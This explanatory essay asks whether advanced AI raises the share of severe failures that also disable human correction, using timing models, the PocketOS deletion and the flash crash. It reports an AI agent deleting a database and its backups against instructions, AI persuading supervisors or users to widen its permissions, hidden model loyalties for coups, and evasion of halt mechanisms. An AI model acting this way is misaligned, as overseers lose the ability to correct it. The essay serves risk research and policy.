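# Does advanced AI make failures that disable correction more likely, relative to failures that are only severe?

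## What separates a correction-disabling failure from a severe one

Much AI safety research concerns the size of possible harm, such as how many people a failure could injure or how much money it could destroy. Other research concerns whether people can correct the fault afterwards. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorder, find the cause and have the fault removed from other aircraft. They can do this only if the recorder survives, somebody understands the aircraft, and a regulator has the power to ground the fleet. An AI failure could destroy similar records, expertise or authority along with whatever else it damages. It is an open question whether such failures will make up a larger share of the total as AI advances and systems plan, write code and operate other software for long stretches without supervision.

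A *severe failure* causes large direct damage, whether or not it affects people's ability to respond. The *capacity to correct* is people's ability to notice a failure, trace its cause, authorise a response and repair the damage. A *correction-disabling failure* removes or lastingly weakens this capacity, for that failure or for later ones.

Suppose an AI system that runs a regional power grid misreads a sensor and cuts off two million people for a day. People die and businesses lose a great deal of money, but alarms sound at once, the logs show the faulty reading, managers order a switch to manual control, and engineers restore power and replace the sensor. This failure is only severe, because people can still correct it. Now suppose the system makes the same error but also overwrites its logs and the only copies of the settings that engineers would need to run the grid by hand. The system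 itself restores power after a day. This failure does the same direct damage, but it also disables correction, because nobody can establish what went wrong or dares to take the system offline.

The four parts of the capacity can fail separately. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. In one case, an Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending out technicians in error, even though staff had noticed the problem and were trying to stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar division from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In their account, control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a break at any point is enough to lose it.

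The word "direct" in the definition of a severe failure matters because many existing definitions treat permanence as part of severity. The EU AI Act's list of "serious incidents", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces, includes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure alongside deaths and serious harm to property. Google DeepMind's definition of "severe harm", which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes, sets no specific threshold and puts the permanent destruction of humanity at the far end of the same spectrum. Such definitions may suit a regulator or a company deciding what to worry about, but they cannot be used to measure how often severe failures disable correction, since some failures would count as severe only because they were irreversible.

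*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) separates reversibility from severity for individual software actions. It sorts the actions open to an AI agent into five classes according to what someone can restore or compensate for afterwards. Severity is treated separately, because an action that somebody can later make good may still do serious harm in the meantime. Under this scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and it is possible only if no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. A perfect log therefore does not guarantee exact restoration, since deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

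### Delayed, local and permanent loss

Losing the capacity to correct is a matter of degree. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Within days it had recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

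PocketOS, then, lost the means of repair, but Railway still had them, and the loss only delayed correction. Railway's website had always allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since given the interface the same 48 hours, so the failure made later correction easier. This case counts as a disabled correction if every destroyed backup does, but not if the loss has to last.

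At the other extreme, a whole society permanently loses the capacity to correct failures, and no outside party retains it. Between the extremes, whether a failure disables correction depends on whose capacity is in question. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a group and a level, so a firm can lose control of its accounts but keep control of its business, and one group can lose control that another retains. Anyone who counts correction-disabling failures therefore has to decide beforehand who must have lost the capacity, and for how long.

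It also matters why a failure goes uncorrected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* files 42 of its 695 cases under "no effective repair". In some of them, the agent's action had removed what a reversal would have needed, which is the mechanism at issue here. In others, somebody declined to act. For example, OpenAI refused to correct or delete a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure. The error remained, but it did not destroy anyone's ability to fix it. The 42 cases, about 6% of the total, are therefore a poor guide to how often failures disable correction, and the collection is also not limited to severe failures.

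### The disabling share

The quantity in dispute is a conditional probability. Write S for a severe failure and D for the loss of the capacity to correct. The *disabling share* is P(D | S), the probability that correction is lost given that a severe failure has occurred; in a set of past cases it is the fraction of severe failures that were also correction-disabling. It combines with the probability of severe failure in the ordinary way:

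P(S and D) = P(S) × P(D | S)

The claim here is that P(D | S), the probability that a severe failure also disables correction, is higher with advanced AI than with earlier AI or no AI, under the same threshold for severity. It is logically independent of the claim that AI causes more failures, or worse ones, which concerns P(S), the probability of a severe failure.

Suppose a society suffers 100 severe failures in a decade, and 5 of them disable correction. In the next decade, with far more AI in use, it suffers 300, of which 9 disable correction. The number of correction-disabling failures has nearly doubled, but their share of severe failures has fallen from 5% to 3%. It would be wrong to cite the higher number as proof that AI failures were becoming less correctable in kind, or the lower share as proof that the society was safer.

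A government deciding whether to allow wider use of a system should look mainly at the number of correction-disabling failures, because 9 failures that a society may not recover from are worse than 5, however many other severe failures there are. It can use the total of 300 to decide how many hospital beds, repair crews and investigators to pay for. The share of severe failures that disable correction matters to anyone planning how to respond once a severe failure has begun. If that share is 3%, a policy of learning from accidents will usually work, because most accidents leave correction possible. At 30% the policy would be reckless, and money would do more good in offline backups, independent logs and staff who can still do the work by hand.

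In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar practical distinction. He argues that governments need response plans for cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly, but that such plans are useless if regaining control is impossible. Only resilience built beforehand can help then, by turning impossible cases into costly ones.

The disabling share can also rise when safety improves. If better safety checks had prevented 60 of the recoverable failures and one of the disabling ones in the first decade described above, 39 severe failures would remain, 4 of them disabling. The share would double to about 10%, although there would be fewer failures of both kinds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about the closest formal counterpart to the disabling share, the probability of a permanent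 loss (extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting human disempowerment) given a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The paper doesn't estimate this probability, and it advises against comparing such conditional probabilities without also giving the overall risk.

Their accounting has a second branch, for permanent losses that no catastrophe precedes. The disabling share leaves out such losses because it counts only severe failures. For example, an AI tool that misfiles a tenth of a hospital's error reports does little direct damage, so it isn't counted as a severe failure, yet it may hide the warning signs of a disaster. *Gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, describes the same problem on the largest scale. Processes like these affect the share indirectly, by making the next severe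 failure harder to correct.

### Two existing classifications

The best-known attempt to grade these outcomes is the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It distinguishes three degrees. *Deviation* covers events that do some harm and are easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a database against instructions. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. The playbook sets the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

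In principle, the scheme has two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. To place examples on these axes, the team reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price: 8 bounded and 4 strict. But they used economic cost to measure both axes, and because the scenarios gave too little detail to price persistence separately, they entered the same estimate for both. Every scenario therefore has equal severity and persistence by construction. The graph can't represent a costly disaster that people quickly bring under control or a low-cost failure that nobody can reverse, which are the cases that would show whether severity and persistence vary independently.

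Persistence also leaves out half of what correction involves. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and they expressly exclude standing the fallen ones up again. It also omits tracing the cause, and they put human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. Their 4 strict scenarios out of 12 therefore don't estimate the share of failures that disable correction. They reflect which scenarios researchers have described in enough detail to estimate the damage, which is unusually easy to do for extinction. The three degrees are still useful for describing how bad a loss of control is, but they cannot show whether permanence is becoming more common among severe events.

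Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, attribute four features to the failures that safety work most neglects. Such failures are plausible enough to pass for normal operation; they arise across models, tools and institutions instead of in a single bad answer; they build up over time; and "they degrade correction", meaning that they weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. This last feature makes lost correction a property in its own right, separate from the size of the damage. They therefore propose that in a safe system, errors should stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable.

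One of their examples is "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer signs off every decision an AI system makes but has no time to read the evidence or no authority to say no. The organisation has a formal process for noticing and stopping failures, but the process doesn't work in practice. An auditor who checked only that a human was present would miss the problem.

Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are. It also groups degraded correction with being hidden, though the two can occur separately. For example, a highly visible attack that wiped a country's tax records would disable correction. Their classification is still a better starting point than the Playbook's for estimating the share of failures that disable correction, because it treats the loss of correction as something to observe directly rather than infer from financial cost.

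### Why the share might rise or fall

Five features of advanced AI give reason to expect that a larger share of failures will disable correction, and the most obvious is speed. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could outpace human decisions, so that a failure runs its course before anyone can authorise a stop. *Coupling* is the degree to which a failure damages the things people need to correct it, and the danger is greatest where coupling is tight.

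Opacity makes failures harder to trace. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an AI agent typically proceeds without recording what it did not know or which assumption it made to fill the gap, which leaves an investigator little to audit.

A persuasive AI system could undermine supervision by convincing its supervisors that an error is correct behavior. Stix and colleagues suggest that future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them wider permissions.

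Relying on AI makes it harder to go back to working without it. After years, people may no longer have the skills they need, or may be unable to agree to switch it off even when they can see that it is failing.

Entrenched power affects who has the authority to correct a failure. *Entrenchment* means that a position of power or dependence becomes so secure that those affected can no longer reverse it. If a government or company used AI to reach such a position, the public might notice a failure and know its cause but have no way to make anyone act.

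AI may lower the share of failures that disable correction by strengthening the capacity to correct. It can read logs much faster than a human team, so forensic analysis, the reconstruction of what happened from the traces left behind, could identify some causes that would otherwise stay unknown. Anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual behaviour, could raise the alarm while the backups are still intact, even when staff are asleep.

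Public scrutiny lets people outside an organisation notice its failures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explores how analysts could use openly available information to detect a loss of control. They would not need the organisation's logs or permission, and AI could let many more people do this work.

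## Models of speed: when harm outruns the response

Whether a fast failure disables correction depends on how quickly the harm grows compared with how long people take to respond. A simple model makes the comparison exact. Suppose a failure begins with an amount of harm H₀ and the harm then grows at a constant rate g, as it might if every computer that a rogue program took over went on to infect others. After a time t the harm is

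H(t) = H₀ · e^(gt)

where e is the constant 2.718... Harm that doubles every day has a g of about 0.69 per day. The response has four steps, one for each part of the capacity to correct, and takes a total time of

T = notice + trace + authorise + act

Suppose also that the means of response (logs, backups, staff, communications, legal authority) survive as long as harm stays below a threshold C, and fail once harm reaches it. People can then still correct the failure if H(T) is less than C. Solving for T gives them a time limit:

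T < ln(C/H₀) / g

Let C be 1,000 times H₀. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so if harm doubles daily, people have about 10 days. Say they need 6 days to notice the failure and trace its cause, 5 to authorise a response and 1 to carry it out. They finish on day 12, when harm is 4,096 times its starting level and they have already lost the means of repair. If AI helps them notice and trace the failure in 1 day, they finish on day 7, when harm is 128 times its starting level, and correction succeeds.

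But AI may also speed up the harm. If harm doubles every 12 hours, the time limit of about ten doublings is only 4.98 days, so the 7-day response is too slow. Better tracing tools would not fix this, because authorisation alone takes 5 days, slightly over the limit even if people could notice, trace and act instantly.

Authorisation is hard to speed up because much of the delay has a purpose. A court has to hear the other side, a legislature has to debate and vote, and patients or customers need time to decide whether they consent. AI can draft a legal filing in a minute, but shortening the other party's time to reply would take away some of their protection. As the technical steps get faster, authorisation makes up a larger share of the response time. In the example, it takes 42% of the 12-day response and 71% of the 7-day one.

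### What the model implies for the disabling share

To apply the model to the disabling share, suppose a failure counts as severe once harm reaches 100 times H₀. With daily doubling, harm passes that level after 6.6 days and reaches C after 10. A failure stopped between those times, as in the 7-day response, is only severe. With 12-hour doubling, this window is half as long, running from 3.3 to 5 days.

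How many responses miss the window depends on how much response times vary. Suppose that an unfinished response is equally likely to finish in the next hour however long it has already taken, and that the average response takes τ days. If L is the level of harm that counts as severe, the model gives

disabling share = (L/C)^(1/(gτ))

With L at a tenth of C, an average response of 5 days and harm that doubles daily, the disabling share is 51%. If harm doubles every 12 hours, the share rises to 72%. If AI also halves the average response time, the share returns to 51%, because the formula uses only the product of the growth rate and the response time. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but comparing them shows that, in this model, AI raises the disabling share if it speeds up harm by a larger factor than it speeds up the response. That is more likely when the response includes waits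 that nobody can shorten.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar comparison for society as a whole, between how fast AI's capabilities grow and how fast people's ability to control them grows. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even a widening gap would not prove that control was inadequate, since existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient.

The timing model also simplifies by assuming exponential growth, which rarely lasts. A computer worm, for example, runs out of vulnerable machines. Other failures do not grow at all. The nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database did its damage before anyone could respond, so recovery depended only on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent could not reach.

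### Coupling and the flash crash

In the model, coupling determines C. If a failing system can't reach the logs, the backups or the people with authority, C is effectively infinite, and the failure is only severe, even if it does terrible damage quickly. If the system controls the only administrator accounts, C may be barely above H₀, and a small failure can remove the means of correcting it.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 in the US stock market was a fast failure with loose coupling. Automated programs, much simpler than today's AI, did a large part of the trading. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US market regulator, described the crash to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). She said the Dow Jones index of large companies lost 573 points, or about 5.5%,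 in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One company's shares opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40 again.

No committee could have authorised a response in that time. The market had a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading automatically after a large enough fall, but the Dow's drop of 9.2% from the previous day's close was too small to trigger it. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange for futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, reported that a narrower safeguard did work when its software paused trading in the main contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover, followed by share prices.

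The exchanges then reversed part of the damage by cancelling trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the plunge. An investor who had sold at half price was below that threshold and got nothing back. The cancelled trades involved 326 securities, according to Schapiro. The trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades but let many others at badly depressed prices stand.

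Tracing the cause took much longer. Traders had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m., and Schapiro still had only working hypotheses when she testified. She noted that orders could now set off trading programs in other markets within milliseconds, whereas investigators of the 1987 crash could concentrate on separate transactions in one or two markets. The regulators did not publish their joint findings until the end of September, months after the market had stabilised. Adding the four steps together therefore overstates the time people need when they can stop a failure without understanding it.

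Correction was possible because the crash distorted prices but left intact the trading records, the exchanges' staff and their rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. Within two weeks the exchanges also proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. The case shows that a failure can be very fast without disabling correction. But the market was heavily regulated and had unusually complete records, so the case is weak evidence about hospitals or software companies.

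### Disempowerment spirals and shared models

In the model, the means of response stay intact until harm reaches C, then disappear all at once. Many real failures would instead weaken the response gradually. Some writers on existential risk call the result a *disempowerment spiral*, a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's ability to respond to it. For example, when organised crime takes over a city, gangs frighten witnesses and bribe the police. Prosecutions become rarer, and the gangs gain more money and influence, which they use to frighten and bribe others.

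A spiral can make an otherwise timely response too late. In the earlier example, where harm doubles daily, the 7-day response finishes almost 3 days before the limit. If the failure also disrupts email and telephones, so that every step takes 50% longer, the response takes 10.5 days and finishes after the limit.

A failure may disable correction by damaging people's understanding, their equipment or their willingness to cooperate. A corrupted monitoring system could hide a problem from engineers who know how to fix it. A political quarrel could prevent a government from ordering a repair that everyone knows is necessary. Recovery usually becomes impossible well before the victim has lost everything. A company may be beyond saving once its key engineers have left, even if it still has customers and cash.

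The weakness also tends to spread beyond the original threat, much as HIV leaves the body open to infections it would normally fight off. An organisation that loses its logs in one failure will also struggle to investigate the next. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would be a spiral of this kind that takes years.

Harm can also prompt a stronger response, as when the flash crash led the exchanges to strengthen their safeguards. Examples of spirals show how correction could fail, but not how often a threat weakens the response rather than strengthening it.

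AI creates a particular form of coupling when the same model does a job and checks the work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that important institutions may fail together if they depend on shared models or infrastructure. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in 1% of its decisions, and an independent checker misses 5% of those errors. Then 1 decision in 2,000 contains an uncaught error. If the checker uses the same model and therefore misses 60% of the errors, the figure rises to 12 in 2,000.

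Shared models could also remove the advantage AI brings to investigations. In the timing example, AI cuts the time for noticing and tracing a failure from 6 days to 1. If a failure disables the model the investigators use, they need 6 days again, or longer if the organisation has let its human investigators go.

### Halts, staged release and slow adoption

Engineers already have ways to make time for a response. An automatic halt, which people authorise in advance, stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit. In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small group of users first. Rollback restores a saved earlier version, which shortens the repair.

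The table applies some of these measures to the hardest version of the example, in which harm doubles every 12 hours and the response takes 7 days. It also covers protecting the logs, backups and other means of response so that they withstand ten times as much harm.

| Measure | Time limit | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 days | 7 days | Too late |
| Means of response withstand ten times more harm | 6.6 days | 7 days | Too late |
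| Release to 1% of users first | 8.3 days | 7 days | In time |
| Halt authorised in advance | 5.0 days | 2 days | In time |

Strengthening the response helps little, because a tenfold increase in C adds only 3.3 doublings. Putting backups completely out of the failing system's reach is much more effective. Staged release works only if the initial harm is proportional to the number of users. Staged release also helps prevent failures altogether, provided that the fault shows up among the first users and not only when millions of copies interact.

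Gruetzemacher recommends automatic halts for accidental losses of control, in which the danger comes from systems interacting too quickly and ends once somebody separates the systems. He considers these halts less suitable for an AI system that is working against its operators, since it could adapt to them. He also argues that a halt mechanism should disconnect the system by default if anything compromises the mechanism itself. A fast halt isn't necessarily automatic. OpenAI's central halt, for instance, stops a model within a minute of an order, but that doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

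Halts that are each sensible alone can also do harm in combination. FOW reported that some firms' trading programs shut down automatically during the flash crash. Schapiro found evidence that firms had withdrawn from the market after prices fell, which left fewer buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the shares that were falling fastest, while other exchanges carried on. Some people thought this drove orders to markets with few buyers, and others thought it attracted buyers. CME Group has urged regulators to require similar pauses and price limits across all markets.

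In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that society can keep up. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of them. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but an organisation then has to test it, retrain staff and change how people work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

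Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most costly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Companies spent more than two decades developing self-driving cars because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand. On this view, organisations will give AI control of important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If part of a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate only that part and leave people in charge of the rest.

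For the failures that still occur, the essay recommends resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit and recover from harm. Measures include systems that default to a safe state, reversible actions, and AI tools for defenders. The essay also favours many competing models over a few dominant ones, because a flaw in a widely shared model would expose every product built on it, much as worms exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the timing model, slow adoption keeps H₀ small, reversible actions shorten the response, and diversity makes it less likely that a system and its checker fail together.

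In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes the premise of slow adoption. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not given it control, so the figure doesn't show that clinical failures are becoming harder to correct. But informal use bypasses staged release, and a hospital with no record of it cannot easily trace a bad recommendation.

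AI Futures Project puts more weight on the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately. It expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years of the essay, and says this growth could be both continuous and extremely fast. The timing model supports that limited point, because harm in the model grows without jumps but can still pass C within days. The two groups disagree mostly about a separate question, whether AI research will accelerate that much.

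The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really is normal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. Their case about misuse therefore depends on resilience and on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

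They point out that software has been better than people at finding some security flaws for years. Although this software was freely available to attackers, it helped defenders more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Even so, they expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk. They acknowledge that the US government has a poor record on resilience. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

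The argument from slow adoption is therefore strongest for accidents in organisations that introduce AI carefully, but slow adoption offers little protection against attackers. Society could keep failures correctable by building resilience, but this requires investment that proponents of resilience say has mostly not been made.

### When containment does the damage

Stopping a failure can also destroy the means of recovering from it. Gruetzemacher divides containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, such as a data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres, parts of communications networks or fleets of robots. Class 2 measures shut down electricity and industrial production over wide areas. He expects a Class 2 shutdown to harm billions of people by interrupting medical care and food and water supplies. He regards it as a last resort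 against the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

Responders would then have to repair damage from both the shutdown and the AI system, with less power and communication available. Ending the shutdown early could waste the effort, because any copies the system had hidden might start up again. Responders would have to keep the shutdown in place until they had removed the threat, while the damage from the shutdown grew.

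In the timing example, the 7-day response ends when harm is 128 times its starting level, below the threshold of 1,000. But if containment does 900 units of damage to the same means of response, the total is 1,028, so the response stops the failure in time but still destroys the capacity to correct it.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. That could be too late when harm is growing exponentially. If harm starts at one unit and doubles daily, it reaches 900 units after 9.8 days. Containment that causes another 900 units would then bring the total to 1,800, far past a threshold of 1,000. To keep the total below 1,000, responders would have to act by day 6.6, when the incident had done just under 100 units of harm and the case for such drastic action would look weak. A better rule would compare the harm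 from containment with the harm responders expect if they wait.

Fear of the damage a shutdown would cause could also lengthen the authorisation step. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but acknowledges that it may not come quickly. He therefore recommends preparing society to withstand the shutdown, with secure supplies of food and medicine and backup sources of power, so that leaders would be more willing to act in time. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophic loss of infrastructure, but according to Gruetzemacher no government has acted on their findings.

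## Arguments and field evidence on entrenched power and dependence

Stopping or repairing a failing system requires someone with the authority to order it and other people willing to carry it out. Backups and off-switches are of little use if whoever controls the system wants it to keep running, or if the people it harms can't manage without it. There are three arguments that advanced AI will make such situations more common. Railway held a spare copy of what PocketOS lost, but these arguments concern whole societies, which may have no outsider with such a copy.

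### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system ever seizing it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't function without human labour and thought.
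3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape the laws that govern it.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and the loss is effectively permanent.

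A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. That reason might weaken if AI companies come to pay most of the tax. Similarly, a government that relies on human police and soldiers has to keep enough of them on its side. The law also ties a government to its citizens, as long as people write it, argue over it and can understand it.

In this argument, people may still notice that something is wrong, and perhaps trace the cause, but they lose the power to authorise a response. Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly cuts off a million people. They can protest, but they can't strike, because nobody employs them, and the government loses no revenue by ignoring them. Seeing the danger in advance might not help much. A company or country that accepted a disadvantage to keep people in charge could lose out to rivals that didn't.

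The argument depends on the premise that institutions serve people largely because they need those people. It fails if rules, habits and moral beliefs would keep institutions serving people they no longer needed. The historical evidence is mixed. Several states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have given their citizens little say in government, but Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Retired people also fit the premise poorly. They supply little labour, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has had to look after a population in which almost nobody was economically useful.

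*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how governments could lose the ability to challenge AI's decisions. Each visible crisis draws money and analysts away from prevention, until nobody remains who could rebuild the preventive work. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These simulated figures are weak evidence of when a real government might reach that point. The mechanism is easier to check, since a government could count how many of its long-term analysts it moves to emergency work and how many return.

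### Power without people who can refuse

Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard.

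Some argue that AI could let a few people take power over the objections of nearly everyone else. They start from the premise that seizing power requires the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. They then suppose that AI systems become able to do these people's work, that a small group can control those systems, and that nobody else has systems strong enough to stop the group in time.

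The paper describes several ways to secure this obedience. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that openly answer to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which the government and the army then adopt without knowing about the loyalty. Or a company's leaders could keep for themselves a model far stronger than anyone else's.

Here people lose the power both to authorise a response and to carry it out. A court could declare the seizure illegal, and everybody might know who was responsible, but no police force would enforce the ruling. A model with a hidden loyalty might also behave normally until the day of the coup, which could stop people from noticing the plot.

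The premise about obedience matters most. AI soldiers and clerks would be useless to plotters if they refused illegal orders as the KGB unit did. But copies of one model are likely to refuse or comply together, whereas people decide separately. Suppose a coup needs 100 officials, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 100 copies of one model replace them, and the copies all decide alike with the same 2% chance of refusing, the chance of full compliance is 98%. Real officials influence one another, so the gap would be smaller in practice. Uniformity can also protect a country, since a developer who reliably trains one model to refuse to help with coups has trained every copy.

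A successful coup usually disables correction for as long as the new regime lasts, with or without AI. AI would increase the share of severe failures that disable correction if it made coups harder to reverse, or more common relative to other severe failures. Past dictators had to fear their own generals, and when they died, their successors often changed course.

### Goals that outlast the people who set them

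Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, consider whether AI could close off those later chances as well. They ask how long an institution could hold to fixed goals if it ran on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do. Human institutions drift because their members die, disagree and reinterpret the rules. AI could prevent this drift if four things are true:

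1. The institution can store a detailed record of its goals digitally and correct any copying errors.
2. Its AI systems apply those goals faithfully, and it can replace any system that drifts with a saved earlier version.
3. The same systems can enforce the goals, so that rebellious staff or citizens pose no threat.
4. No outside rival is strong enough to force a change.

They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

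Storage is the easiest part to defend. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each piece of each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. Every year, the institution restores each piece to the version that most copies share. An error survives only if two copies of the same piece are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 3,400 years. With nine copies, five must be corrupted together, which happens about once in 80 million years. This works only if the copies fail independently, and it doesn't fix mistakes that were already in the original.

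More depends on whether AI systems would apply the goals faithfully. For that, developers would have to know how to make a system pursue a stated goal in circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing it. Progress in controlling AI would therefore make this kind of lock-in easier, although it would also prevent many accidents.

The absence of strong rivals matters nearly as much. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, power could stay concentrated permanently if defenders kept a lasting advantage over attackers. The essay gives the example of space settlement, where whoever reaches a star system first could keep it indefinitely if star systems are easy to defend.

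Under lock-in, people might notice a failure, trace it and agree on a remedy, but nobody could authorise a change that conflicted with the fixed goals. However, an institution could also lock in regular elections, independent audits and a procedure for amending its own rules, which would protect the capacity to correct. Lock-in raises the share of failures that disable correction only when the goals leave no room for revision, and a group that had just seized power would have an obvious motive to choose such goals.

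### Slow erosion and organised resistance

These arguments differ in how suddenly people lose control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions in her scenario include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic upheaval and loss of trust.

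If an attack closes a country's banks for a week and people trust the government's assurances, they wait, and the banks reopen. After years of smaller outages and fabricated official statements, the same attack might start a panic that no announcement could stop.

A decisive takeover does severe harm and ends correction in the same event, so the disabling share rises only if such takeovers become more frequent relative to ordinary disasters. Accumulation raises the share by making ordinary disasters harder to correct. In the timing model, it would lower C, the level of harm at which the means of response fail. In the example where harm doubles daily, halving C raises the share from 51% to 63%, even if the speeds of spread and response stay the same. Accumulation should also be observable, because recovery from moderate failures would take longer each time.

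In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat the public as onlookers. He argues that they describe only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out the ways people would push back. He lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

People respond to what they think is happening, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. If enough workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it even if AI wasn't the cause. People may also resist AI out of *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Jedlička also expects an opposing camp of people who depend on AI for work or companionship, and possibly open conflict between the two camps. Early decisions can commit a whole industry to one path, as when the British parliament set a standard railway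 gauge in 1846. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds.

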